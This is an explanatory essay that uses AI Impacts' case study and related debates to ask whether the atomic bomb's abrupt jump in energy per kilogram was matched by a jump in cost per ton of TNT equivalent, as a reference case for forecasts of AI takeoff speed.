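# Do transformative technologies improve abruptly on every measure? The atomic bomb and its cost per unit of explosive power

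## What counts as an abrupt improvement, and on which measure

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in August 1945 released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that as late as 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT. Five years later, a single bomb of about 4.6 tonnes exploded over Nagasaki with the energy of some 21,000 tons of TNT, and people still cite it as the standard example of a sudden technological leap. But *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by AI Impacts, the research group Grace wrote for, estimates that early nuclear weapons cost at least as much per unit of energy as TNT, though the group calls its evidence weak. A technology can improve abruptly in energy per kilogram without improving abruptly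 in cost per unit of energy.

An atomic bomb draws its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus. Each split frees more neutrons, and if these split more than one further nucleus on average, the reaction grows exponentially. Sustaining this chain reaction takes a minimum amount of uranium-235 or plutonium, the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller piece. The Hiroshima bomb reached a critical mass by firing one piece of uranium into another, and the Nagasaki bomb by compressing a ball of plutonium with shaped explosive charges. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, built both. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts American spending from the discovery of fission to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, nearly all of it in the last three years, with a little over 125,000 people at work at the peak.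 Engineers state the energy of an explosion in tons of TNT equivalent, the mass of TNT that would release as much energy; by convention one ton is 4.184 billion joules. Dividing a weapon's TNT equivalent by its own mass gives its relative effectiveness factor, which is 1 for TNT and about 4,500 for the Nagasaki bomb.

Much of the recent interest in the bomb's cost comes from people who forecast AI. They disagree about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI will go from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that a sudden jump in ability could give one party a lead large enough to dominate its rivals, or make the outcome depend on a single release of a system. To learn how often technologies jump, AI Impacts looked for past cases, and the bomb was an obvious candidate. Ord studied it as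 a reference case for other transformative technologies, since its builders knew from the start how important it would be and all five major powers of the war attempted it. The choice of measure is a problem in the AI debate too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that some forecasters define takeoff by what AI systems can do and others by the growth of economic output.

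### Sizing a jump in years

An improvement can be called abrupt only on a particular measure, compared with that measure's own past. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, a study of electronic components, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) ask for three things to be specified before a technological change is called sudden: the attribute, the benchmark that represents the state of the art, and the time resolution. The benchmark matters because a single record-holding specimen can improve sharply while the products people can buy do not. M'Hamdi and Jeong use the 99th percentile of each year's products instead of the single best. Time resolution matters because a series with one reading per century will show a jump wherever growth sped up for a few decades, even if progress within those decades was smooth.

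AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have suggested, and most of the later discussion uses this definition. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the progress came early. A discontinuity of at least ten years is "substantial", and one of at least a hundred years is "large".

Extrapolating requires some idea of the trend's shape. For many technologies that shape is exponential, a roughly constant percentage improvement every year, as in Moore's law for computer chips. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites eleven publications, from 1965 to 2016, in support of this as the long-run pattern for individual technologies. On an exponential trend the size of a jump is

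**years of progress = ln(new level ÷ level the trend predicted) ÷ past yearly growth rate**

where ln is the natural logarithm. The reasoning behind it is short. A measure growing at a rate r multiplies by e^r each year, and so by e^(rn) over n years. Setting e^(rn) equal to the ratio between the new level and the predicted one, and solving for n, gives the formula. Strictly, r is the continuously compounded rate: for a measure that rises 2% from one year to the next, r is ln 1.02, or 0.0198, which is close enough to 0.02 that nobody need care. For a measure that rises 50% a year, r is ln 1.5, or 0.405, and the difference is worth keeping.

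Suppose a measure suddenly reaches twice its predicted level. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so if the measure had been growing 2% a year, the doubling equals 0.693 ÷ 0.0198, or about 35 years of progress. At 50% a year, it equals 0.693 ÷ 0.405, or 1.7 years, far short of the ten-year standard. Real technologies span about this range. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports rates measured by Magee and colleagues that run from 3.1% to 65% a year. An unexpected doubling would equal 23 years of progress at the lowest of these rates and 1.4 years at the highest.

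The size of a discontinuity in years depends on both how far the measure jumped and how slowly it had been improving before. Very large figures usually require a big jump and slow earlier progress. A thousandfold rise counts as about 6,900 years of progress if the measure had been growing by a tenth of a percent a year, but only 17 years if it had been growing by half every year. When past growth was slow, a small error in estimating it can change the figure greatly, because the calculation divides by the growth rate. Halving the estimated growth rate doubles the number of years, even though nothing about the new invention has changed.

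The formula compares the new level with the level predicted for that date, rather than the last recorded level. This amounts to subtracting the years since the last record, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does in an example with a linear trend. In the example, a measure that had been gaining two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago and now stands at 800. The 200 extra units equal 100 years of gains at the old rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. If a measure stagnates for a century and then makes up the shortfall in one step, the discontinuity is zero. For a cost, where lower is better, the same arithmetic applies to the inverse, such as tons of TNT equivalent per dollar.

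Identifying an abrupt improvement takes a lot of judgment. Researchers have to decide whether the past trend was linear or exponential and when the relevant past begins, and if the data are scattered or sparse, almost any new point will fall some distance off the trend line. AI Impacts therefore uses a separate label, "robust", for cases in which a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from an established trend.

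The definition excludes two kinds of event that people might call abrupt. One is rapid progress that matches the existing trend, such as another doubling in a measure that has doubled every year for twenty years. The other is the first appearance of something. AI Impacts gives the example of Xootr scooters, whose number went from zero to one on the first day of production, which by the formula is infinitely many years of progress. Every new product makes such a jump on some measure, so the group excludes these cases and looks for jumps in quantities that were already improving.

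### Many measures for one invention

AI Impacts lists eight measures for the cotton gin, the machine that pulls seeds out of cotton fibre. They include cotton ginned per minute in a laboratory, cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of workers injured, and how common the machines are. A new gin might double the laboratory rate but barely reduce the cost if labour in the gin house was never the main expense. Economists who study products have long separated a product's technical characteristics from the services it performs for users, a distinction M'Hamdi and Jeong trace to Saviotti and Metcalfe in 1984. AI Impacts sorts its measures along similar lines. A "feature" is a good quality that falls well short of the purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" approximates that purpose. A "value proxy" approximates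 what the effort is worth all things considered, and AI Impacts puts the cost-effectiveness of explosives in this category.

For bombs, the measures that matter in the dispute are these:

| Measure | Typical unit | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram | kilograms of TNT equivalent per kilogram of bomb | the energy released and the weight |
| Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | dollars per ton | the energy released and the cost of making the explosive or bomb |
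| Delivered cost | dollars per ton on the target | the above, plus aircraft, crews, fuel and losses |
| Cost per area destroyed | dollars per square kilometre | the above, plus how much ground a given attack ruins |
| Strategic effect | no agreed unit | what possession of the weapon lets a country do to its rivals |

### Three ways to count cost

Cost per ton of TNT equivalent depends on which spending is counted. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more bomb once the plants and the knowledge exist. Average cost is all the spending to date, including research and factories, divided by the number of bombs made. Suppose a programme spends $1 billion on plants and research, then $20 million on materials and labour for each bomb. The marginal cost is $20 million throughout. The average cost is just over $1 billion after the first bomb, $120 million after ten and $30 million after a hundred.

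The gap between average and marginal cost was bound to be wide for the Manhattan Project, because so much of its money went into buildings. Ord estimates that about two thirds of the spending went on constructing facilities and one third on operating them. At the gaseous diffusion plant, one of the plants that separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, construction accounted for 89% of the cost. TNT was an established industrial product, and its makers could spread the cost of their factories over a large output, so its average and marginal costs should have been fairly close. Choosing between average and marginal cost therefore changes the bomb's figure a lot and TNT's only a little.

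Which figure is correct depends on the decision. A government deciding in 1946 whether to order another bomb would care about marginal cost, since it could not recover the billions already spent. A government deciding in 1942 whether to start a bomb program would care about the total cost and how many bombs it expected to get. Average cost also falls as the stockpile grows, so whether it shows a jump depends partly on when it is measured.

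Delivered cost adds the expense of getting the explosive to its target. For bombs carried by aircraft it comes to roughly

**delivered cost per ton = production cost per ton + cost of one flight ÷ (tons carried × relative effectiveness factor)**

with the cost of a flight covering fuel, crew, wear, and the expected loss of aircraft shot down. Loads that go astray raise both terms. Energy per kilogram, in the form of the relative effectiveness factor, appears here in the denominator, so a weapon that costs as much as TNT to make can still be far cheaper to deliver. How much that matters depends on how large a share of the bill delivery was to begin with. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, raises this as a possible exception to her own result: one plane can carry a nuclear weapon where a rain of small bombs needs many, so the cost of deploying weapons might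 have moved more abruptly than the cost of making them. The line between the categories is not always clean in the accounts, either. Ord's $1.83 billion includes $76 million for refitting bombers, training their crews and related logistics.

### From energy to destruction and strategy

A ton of TNT equivalent is a unit of energy, but an attacker wants destruction, which doesn't rise in proportion to energy. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, so the area it flattens grows with the two-thirds power, and a thousand times the energy flattens about a hundred times the area. The same energy split among many small, well-spread bombs would flatten more, because one large explosion wastes much of its energy on ground it has already ruined. Firebombs carry little explosive energy and do their damage by setting a city alight, so comparing them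 with an atomic bomb in dollars per ton of TNT equivalent would be close to meaningless. Dollars per square kilometre destroyed at least puts them on one scale.

Grace also considers a weapon's effect on the chance of winning the war and on the national interest. These are closer to what a government cares about than destruction per dollar, but she doesn't try to measure them. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), asks how many years of lead in a technology a country would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on its rivals. The shorter the lead needed, the more abrupt the technology in the sense that matters for power. One commenter on Christiano's piece objected to using dollars and tons as units, because they make a bombing campaign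 of many months look interchangeable with a single mission, and proposed counting the time it takes to destroy each target.

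## Theory: why one measure can jump while another barely moves

A bomb's energy per kilogram depends mostly on the physics of its explosive. Its cost per ton of TNT equivalent also depends on the price of factories and labour, when people choose to build it, and how much they rush. People consider cost when making those last two choices, which gives some reason to expect that a new technology will arrive at an unremarkable cost even if its physics is extraordinary.

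### The empty range between chemical and nuclear energy

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compared the energy stored in a kilogram of various materials. The table below gives some of her figures and the ratios to TNT calculated from them.

| Material | Source of the energy | Megajoules per kilogram | Multiple of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | chemical | 3 | 0.65 |
| TNT | chemical | 4.6 | 1 |
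| Gasoline | chemical | 44.4 | 10 |
| Hydrogen (compressed) | chemical | 142 | 31 |
| Tritium | radioactive decay | 583,529 | 127,000 |
| Uranium (in a breeder reactor) | fission | 80,620,000 | 17.5 million |

Gasoline and hydrogen store more energy per unit of weight than TNT partly because they burn oxygen from the air, whose weight the figures leave out, while TNT contains its own oxygen. Hydrogen stores the most of any chemical source on Grace's list. Tritium, the lowest nuclear source, stores about 4,100 times as much, and nothing on the list falls between them. Tritium releases its energy over years, so the gap is wider for materials that might explode. Uranium stores nearly 570,000 times as much as hydrogen.

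A TNT molecule weighs almost the same as a uranium-235 atom, but it releases about 11 electronvolts when it explodes, while the uranium nucleus releases about 200 million when it splits. Grace attributes the difference to the forces involved. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons, which the electromagnetic force holds in place, while nuclear reactions draw on the much stronger force that binds protons and neutrons together.

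AI Impacts attributes the jump in energy per kilogram to this gap rather than to the chain reaction. If that is right, other uses of nuclear energy should show similar jumps. AI Impacts suggests that a far-future switch from chemical to nuclear fuel would sharply increase the density of energy storage, though arguably without sharply reducing its cost. Christiano notes in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity, and he suggests that war is unusually sensitive to energy density. A power station stays in one place, so it gains little from light fuel unless the electricity is also cheaper.

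### Why the first bomb could not be feeble

A gap between two kinds of fuel doesn't guarantee a jump in the devices people make from them. The Nagasaki bomb released about 19,000 megajoules per kilogram of its total weight, which is well inside the empty range in the table. Its energy came from the fission of roughly one kilogram of plutonium, and the other 4.6 tonnes were casing, conventional explosive, and plutonium that never split. A worse design would have released less energy per kilogram, and in principle the first nuclear bomb could have been barely better than TNT, followed by steady improvement.

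Many technologies start out only slightly better than their rivals and then improve faster. Grace's example is the turbojet car, which could in principle reach a far higher top speed than a car with an internal combustion engine. The first turbojet cars to take the land speed record were only slightly faster than their rivals, but their speeds were rising more quickly and kept rising after they had passed the older cars.

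Nuclear weapons could not start at the bottom like this because of the critical mass. Grace lists the ways to make a bomb release less energy per kilogram: put in less fissile material, make the bomb smaller so that the casing takes up more of the weight, or contain the material less well. Each of these lets more neutrons escape, and a small loss of neutrons can make a chain reaction die out instead of growing. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After n generations of neutrons, the number of fissions under way has multiplied by k^n. Ten thousand generations multiply it by about 22,000 if k is 1.001, and divide it by about 22,000 if k is 0.999. A bomb needs k well above 1 because it has only about a microsecond before it blows itself apart.

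Grace distinguishes this threshold from the jump in explosive power, though people sometimes confuse the two. The threshold is the point at which a single pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to violently reactive as somebody adds more material. The jump was in the record for explosive power per kilogram, which went from under 2 to about 4,500 times that of TNT. The critical mass affects the record by ruling out weak early bombs that might otherwise have filled the range between those numbers.

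The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in a comment on Grace's essay that designers can make nuclear explosions almost as small as they like. Plutonium from power reactors tends to start its chain reaction too early, so a bomb made from it would "fizzle" with a yield below a kiloton. The United States built the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon that yielded as little as 10 tons of TNT, less than half the power of a mine the British exploded on the Somme in 1916.

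A reply to Gwern's comment said that Grace meant energy per kilogram, and on that measure the Davy Crockett is similar to other nuclear weapons. Its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms and released more than 400 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. The reply added that nobody will build a weak bomb before a strong one unless the weak one is cheaper or easier to make. Nobody in the exchange knew whether a feeble bomb would have been much easier to make in 1945, but the costs suggest that it wouldn't. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's money went into building factories and producing fissile material, according to a figure that AI Impacts quotes, and a bomb that fizzles needs a critical mass just as a good one does. Gwern similarly guessed that nothing feeble came before the first test because fissile material was extremely scarce and a full-strength bomb was not much harder to make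 once you had it.

Another reason early bombs were not as bad as early versions of other machines is that their designers had the theory first. A commenter on Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2021), *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a transcript of a group discussion about how technologies progress, compares the bomb with the steam engine. Thomas Savery invented the first commercial steam engine in 1698, but Sadi Carnot didn't work out how efficient such an engine could possibly be until 1824. Builders in between went by trial and error, and their engines were very wasteful. The bomb's designers could calculate the greatest possible yield and how much they would gain by purifying their material further. The commenter concludes that the first bombs came close to the physical optimum, given the plants available. That seems too generous, because on Grace's figures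 the best explosive of 1960 was 5 million times as potent as TNT, or about a thousand times better than the Nagasaki bomb. Having the theory first explains why the first device worked when they tried it, but early bombs could still be improved a lot.

### Built as soon as it pays

Physics explains the jump in energy per kilogram, but not the cost of that energy. Grace offers two explanations for why cost-effectiveness might stay steady through such a jump. The first is about timing. If many possible projects all get a little cheaper every year, then a project that is a very good bargain this year was already a decent one last year, and somebody would have done it then. So projects get done when they first become worthwhile, which is when they are only just worth the money. On this account, a new technology can suddenly be very good only if it is also very expensive.

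A small illustrative model makes the reasoning exact. Suppose a project's cost falls at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is C₀e^(−rt). Let V be the project's value, measured as what the buyer would otherwise have spent to get the same result with existing technology. For a bomb, V is the cost of doing the same damage with TNT. The buyer builds when the project's cost has fallen to V, so value per dollar at that point is V ÷ V = 1.

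The value the buyer gets per dollar does not depend on the power of the invention. If V is a thousand times larger, the buyer still gets one dollar of value per dollar spent, but builds sooner. The break-even date comes earlier by ln(1,000) ÷ r, which is 138 years if r is 5% a year. The much more powerful device is built at a much higher price, so energy per kilogram jumps even though value per dollar does not.

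All this depends on somebody having the idea in time. If the idea arrives d years after the break-even date, cost has gone on falling meanwhile, and the buyer gets

**value per dollar at first building = V ÷ (V × e^(−rd)) = e^(rd)**

At 5% a year, an idea that comes 5 years late gives e^0.25, or 1.28 dollars of value per dollar. An idea that comes 20 years late gives e^1, or 2.72. Faster declines in cost make lateness count for much more:

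| Years late | Cost falls 5% a year | Cost falls 20% a year | Cost falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 2.72 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 54.6 | 22,000 |

So the model can produce a jump in cost-effectiveness, but only if the idea comes very late or costs fall very fast. If costs fall 5% a year, the idea would have to come 46 years late to give a tenfold improvement on existing technology.

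The atomic bomb's traits fit this explanation, but as Grace says, its history doesn't. The bomb was enormously powerful, enormously expensive, and cost about as much as TNT per unit of energy. But the explanation also requires that people considered a bomb in, say, 1930, found it too expensive, and waited, and nobody did. Leo Szilard had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, but he knew of no element that would sustain one, and few physicists believed nuclear weapons were possible until about 1939, just after the discovery of fission. Within a few years the American government had committed roughly 1% of a year's national output to the bomb. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists this late understanding among the traits of the bomb that might be related to its jump: by the time anybody saw that nuclear weapons were possible, they were already well worth a huge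 effort. This means that d was greater than zero in the model.

This counts against the timing explanation, though less decisively than it might seem. If the cost of the necessary industry had been falling by 5% a year, an idea 20 years late would have produced a weapon 2.7 times as cost-effective as TNT. Estimates of what bombs and explosives cost in the 1940s are so rough that an advantage of that size could easily go undetected. The explanation's assumption that cost declined smoothly is weaker. Before 1939 no sum of money would have bought a bomb, because nobody knew what to spend it on. The discovery of fission cut the cost at once from effectively infinite to some finite figure, and nothing in the model implies that this figure should have been close to the price of the equivalent TNT.

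In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to arrive abruptly, makes the more general objection that this style of argument assumes a world without "secrets". He takes the term from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for things that are knowable but that few people know yet. If everyone can see which research is worthwhile and can raise the money for it, good projects get done on time. Yudkowsky thinks many important advances happen outside the areas that get most of the money, and he gives the first atomic pile and bomb, compared with all military research, as an example. He is clearly right about 1938, but the example is less clear by 1942, because several of the powers at war had begun research on a bomb, as one would expect if large returns attract effort once people know about them.

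### Searching where it matters

Grace's other explanation is that people search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most. If there are many small improvements to find, hard searching turns them up one after another and progress looks smooth. A quality that nobody works on can stand still for decades and then leap when an unrelated discovery affects it. Buyers of explosives care a great deal about energy per dollar and somewhat less about energy per kilogram, so smooth costs and a jump in energy density are roughly what we would expect if this explanation is right. Grace thinks the bomb gives it some support. She guesses that progress generally gets smoother as a measure gets closer to what people want, and her later survey did find more jumps in secondary features of a technology than in its overall performance.

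AI Impacts says it examined cost because some plausible theories of continuous progress predict smooth cost-effectiveness much more strongly than smooth energy density. A jump in energy per kilogram is therefore only weak evidence against those theories, while a jump in energy per dollar would seriously undermine them.

But a lack of interest probably doesn't explain why energy per kilogram had been improving so slowly. Militaries had good reason to want lighter explosives, which cost less to deliver, but chemists still had not got past about twice the power of TNT. More likely, chemistry had few improvements left to offer. Small cost savings were still available, such as diluting TNT with ammonium nitrate, a cheaper explosive, to make the amatol that filled many wartime bombs. If chemistry was the limit, the condition that matters in Grace's explanation is the supply of small steps, and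 how much people care matters mainly because it determines whether they take them.

An intense search for cheaper explosives explains why the price of TNT moved gradually, but not why a weapon from an entirely different industry first cost about the same per unit of explosive power. Explaining that requires some link between the two, and the only one so far is the timing argument, which fits the history of the bomb badly.

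### Paying for speed

Grace's essay on the physics reaches a different possible explanation through a puzzle about spending. Progress in explosives was very slow until America spent a fortune, and then it was very fast. But if the physics argument is correct, the spending did not determine the size of the leap. Humanity could have known about nuclear reactions for centuries and put a tiny effort into weapons each year, and the first working weapon would still have been far more powerful than TNT. So it looks like a coincidence that the spending and the leap were both so large.

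Part of the explanation may be that nobody could buy a small nuclear programme. Grace compares this to toothpaste. If a shop sells it only in large buckets, you will probably buy a bucket and be glad of it, but the same bucket is a bad deal once the shop also sells small tubes. If nuclear weapons had been available at many levels of power and cost, the best choice in 1942 would probably have been some intermediate amount. But even the cheapest working bomb was very powerful, so the choice was between spending a great deal and getting nothing.

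The war also raised V, because governments planned to do more bombing. In the model above, a tenfold rise in V makes the break-even date 46 years earlier if costs fall 5% a year, so a new weapon is more likely to be worth building as soon as it becomes possible. The war gave governments a reason to pay for speed as well. Grace suggests that nuclear weapons were extremely cost-effective when physicists first thought of them, and that America could have had them much more cheaply by going slowly, but kept paying for earlier delivery until the bombs were only about as good a deal as the weapons they replaced.

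Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient programme would spend $500 million on bombs that replace $2 billion worth of ordinary bombing, which is four dollars of value for every dollar spent. A government at war can't wait to find out which kind of plant works best, so it builds several kinds at once and might spend $2 billion on the same bombs, getting only one dollar of value per dollar. An observer who saw only the final accounts would conclude that the new weapon was no cheaper than TNT, although without the rush it could have been four times cheaper.

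Grace has two pieces of evidence for this. Enriching uranium by several methods in parallel accounted for around half of the Manhattan Project's cost, and other countries' later nuclear projects were much cheaper. The parallel plants are good evidence of haste, but the later projects are weaker evidence because their managers knew that an atomic bomb would work, which the Americans had not known at the start. As one commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* remarks, the Second World War produced all sorts of superweapon programmes, and the secret that mattered was which one would work. That was no longer a secret after August 1945, so later countries would have saved money even if they had hurried just as much.

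The argument also has a gap. A government that weighs each extra payment against the time it buys will stop when the next month saved costs more than a month is worth. That could happen while the programme as a whole is still an excellent bargain, so paying for speed pushes cost-effectiveness down towards par, but there is no particular reason for it to stop there. The argument also applies mainly to average cost. Duplicate factories and rushed construction raise the average cost of a bomb, but they raise the marginal cost only to the extent that hurried plants are also expensive to run, and the marginal cost is the one AI Impacts found to be near that of TNT. Spending for speed therefore explains well why the first few bombs were so expensive on average, but only partly explains why the next bomb was not a bargain either.

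Grace acknowledges that her explanation leaves a coincidence. Physicists discovered how to make weapons of unprecedented power just before the largest war in history, and she can find no reason why the two happened together. She calls her guesses speculative. If the timing was luck, then luck may also be a large part of why the atomic bomb cost about as much as TNT per unit of explosive power.

### Poorer versions come first

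In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano makes a case for gradual progress in AI that also applies to technology in general. Before anyone can build an excellent version of something, somebody can build a slightly worse version that has almost as large an effect. The technology's effect therefore builds up over a series of inferior versions, and the excellent one is a modest improvement on what is already in use.

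The argument also applies to investment. If it is worth raising a large sum for a project today, it was probably worth raising half as much six months ago for a lesser version and collecting the profits in the meantime. Christiano says he is surprised when research produces something worth much more than was spent on it, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked for its success. For him, whether there is a discontinuity depends on when people build the first version. If they build it somewhat before it would be very important, its importance then grows as they improve it.

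Christiano gives two beliefs in support of this in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*. He is more confident that it generally takes a lot of work to do anything valuable, especially in a field where many people have already been looking. He is slightly less sure that larger returns draw more people in. Yudkowsky agrees about the work but says it doesn't get Christiano to his conclusion. He says a job sometimes takes 20 people or 200, and there isn't always a predecessor that could do much of the same thing. Christiano also needs the benefits to grow smoothly with the money spent, with no large thresholds on the way.

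Fission illustrates that last requirement. In the debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that about an hour before the first pile went critical at the University of Chicago, there was a pile that was almost critical. It contained nearly all the same technology but produced hardly any power. One can always find a slightly worse version of a technology by looking hard enough, but that version may not be almost as useful. For the bomb, the inference from "slightly worse" to "almost as useful" fails completely, since no pre-atomic bomb did a tenth of the damage for a tenth of the money.

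Christiano agrees, writing in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that the arguments for a discontinuity are much stronger for the bomb than for any other technology. There are only a few kinds of potential energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear, and the course of a war is sensitive to how much energy a weapon carries for its weight. Because of the chain reaction, making a nuclear weapon weaker or less reliable doesn't make it much cheaper, so it is hard for an early one to be worse than its successors in any way except cost. His general argument for continuous progress requires a cheap, inferior version to come first, and the bomb had no such version. He concludes that believing in continuous progress doesn't lead to a strong prediction about nuclear weapons either way.

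Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of reply. He objects that the 2018 essay treats smooth progress as the default and then finds some reason to dismiss each case that doesn't fit. This objection mostly fails for the bomb, because the reasons for treating it as an exception could be known beforehand. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, calculated in March 1940 that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of thousands of tons of ordinary explosive. Anyone who read their memorandum could have predicted a leap in energy per kilogram five years before it happened.

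By the same reasoning, if a nuclear weapon can be inferior only by being expensive, an immature nuclear industry should make few bombs at a high price, though each is already devastating. Producing fissile material was the slow part, and it could expand plant by plant as an ordinary industry does. Another commenter on Christiano's piece thinks the bomb would have arrived much more abruptly without that bottleneck. On this view, the gradual change should be in the bomb's cost, which would start high and fall as production grew.

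## Reconstructed figures: the atomic bomb's energy per kilogram and cost per ton of TNT

AI Impacts' case study of explosives, published on 31 December 2014 and last revised in December 2020, estimates both the atomic bomb's energy per kilogram and its cost. The energy figures hold up under almost any reasonable change to the inputs. The cost figures come from a few old prices, a wartime anecdote and a bomb count on a question-and-answer website, and correcting them changes the comparison with TNT considerably.

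### Eleven doublings in three years

AI Impacts tracked energy per kilogram by combining an online timeline of explosives with a published list of relative effectiveness factors. Gunpowder, the earliest explosive, dates from around the year 800 and has a factor of about 0.5. The best explosive before the bomb was hexanitrobenzene, with a factor of 1.8, which AI Impacts dates to 1942. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, had a factor of about 4,500. The table also includes the best hydrogen bomb of 1960 and lists the number of doublings between successive entries.

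| Year | Explosive | Relative effectiveness factor | Doublings since the previous entry | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 800 | Gunpowder | 0.5 | – | – |
| 1942 | Hexanitrobenzene | 1.8 | 1.8 | 618 |
| 1945 | Fat Man | 4,500 | 11.3 | 0.27 |
| 1960 | Mark 41 hydrogen bomb | 5 million | 10.1 | 1.5 |

AI Impacts estimates that the jump in 1945 was equal to about 7,000 years of progress, a figure that can be reproduced from the first three rows. A rise from 0.5 to 1.8 over 1,142 years is a growth rate of ln(3.6) ÷ 1,142, or 0.00112 a year. Fat Man was 2,500 times as effective as hexanitrobenzene, and at that rate an increase of this size would take ln(2,500) ÷ 0.00112, or just under 7,000 years.

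Rounder numbers give a smaller answer. If the factor rose from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years and then jumped to 4,500, the growth rate is ln(4) ÷ 1,000, or 0.00139 a year, the jump is a factor of 2,250, and the result is about 5,600 years. Nearly all of the difference comes from the growth rate. Rounding 1.8 up to 2 and 1,142 years down to 1,000 makes past progress look 24% faster, while the logarithm of the jump shrinks by only about 1%. Grace (2015), in a blog post introducing the investigation, did the same calculation with different rounding and got something like 6,000 years. The post counts fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years, then more than eleven at once. Two doublings in 1,100 years is one every 550 years, and eleven at that rate take 6,050 years.

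The choice of trend matters more than the rounding. If explosives had been improving along a straight line, gaining 1.3 units in 1,142 years, the bomb would have come about 4 million years early. If the trend leaves out gunpowder and starts with nitroglycerin, which chemists first made in 1847 and which has a factor of about 1.5, the bomb was about 4,000 years early. AI Impacts also tried a straight line and an exponential without gunpowder, and reports that the bomb was more than 3,000 years early on both. Even if explosives had gone from 1 to 1.8 within a single century, the bomb would have been about 1,300 years early. The exact number therefore doesn't mean much, but it is hard to find a trend that brings it near the 100 years at which AI Impacts starts calling a discontinuity large.

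The factors are also based on the weight of the explosive alone for chemical explosives, but on the weight of the whole bomb for Fat Man. AI Impacts points out that this modestly understates the jump. The Grand Slam, the heaviest conventional bomb of the war, weighed 9.9 tonnes and exploded with the energy of about 6.5 tons of TNT, which gives the whole bomb a factor of 0.66. Fat Man released about 6,800 times as much energy per kilogram as the Grand Slam, and using this comparison adds some 900 years to the jump.

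The jump would be slightly smaller, by roughly 250 years, if it were measured using Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) compares the two designs and calculates that Little Boy got 15 kilotons out of a 4,400-kilogram package, about 3,400 times the energy of the same mass of TNT. Little Boy fissioned only about 1.3% of its 64 kilograms of uranium. Fat Man fissioned about 15% of its 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, but squeezing the plutonium took 2,400 kilograms of explosive lenses, a 120-kilogram uranium shell around the core and a 520-kilogram aluminium sphere, all inside an outer case of another 1,400 kilograms. The tenfold improvement in the use of the fuel therefore raised the energy per kilogram of bomb only slightly.

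That dead weight left room for improvement after the war. Wellerstein quotes the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, who wrote in 1987 that the best pure fission warheads had reached about 0.1 kilotons per kilogram, or 100,000 times TNT. Hydrogen bombs, which use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of light nuclei, had reached about 6 kilotons per kilogram. Their usual fuel, lithium deuteride, releases 50 kilotons per kilogram fused, against 17 for a kilogram of uranium-235 that fissions. The most efficient American weapon, the 25-megaton Mark 41, accounts for the ratio of 5 million that Grace gives for 1960. The record for energy per kilogram grew by about 60% a year between 1945 and 1960, and doubled nearly as many times in those fifteen years as in the leap to the first atomic bombs.

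The record for energy per kilogram then stopped rising. In 1961 American officials thought they could build a 100-megaton bomb weighing 13.6 tonnes, or 7.35 kilotons per kilogram, and a year later they thought 11 might be possible, but the United States built neither. Wellerstein finds that the weapons still in the American stockpile yield between 0.1 and 3 kilotons per kilogram. Accurate missiles had made very large yields unnecessary, and designers were working on small warheads instead.

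### How AI Impacts priced a ton of TNT equivalent

The cost half of the case study has five entries, all in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Dollars per ton of TNT equivalent | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, "1920" | 5,600 | $1.18 a pound × 2,000 pounds ÷ a relative effectiveness factor of 0.42 |
| TNT, "1920" | 10,500 | about $5.20 a pound × 2,000 pounds |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, marginal | 16,800 | $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons |
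| Atomic bomb, 1946, average | 111,000 | $20 billion ÷ (9 bombs × 20,000 tons) |
| American weapons, 2013 plan | 400 | $60 billion ÷ (3,000 weapons × 50,000 tons) |

The two chemical prices come from hearings before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. The subcommittee heard that TNT would cost 44 cents a pound on average and ammonium nitrate between 10 and 15.5 cents. AI Impacts chose these chemicals because they are the ingredients of amatol.

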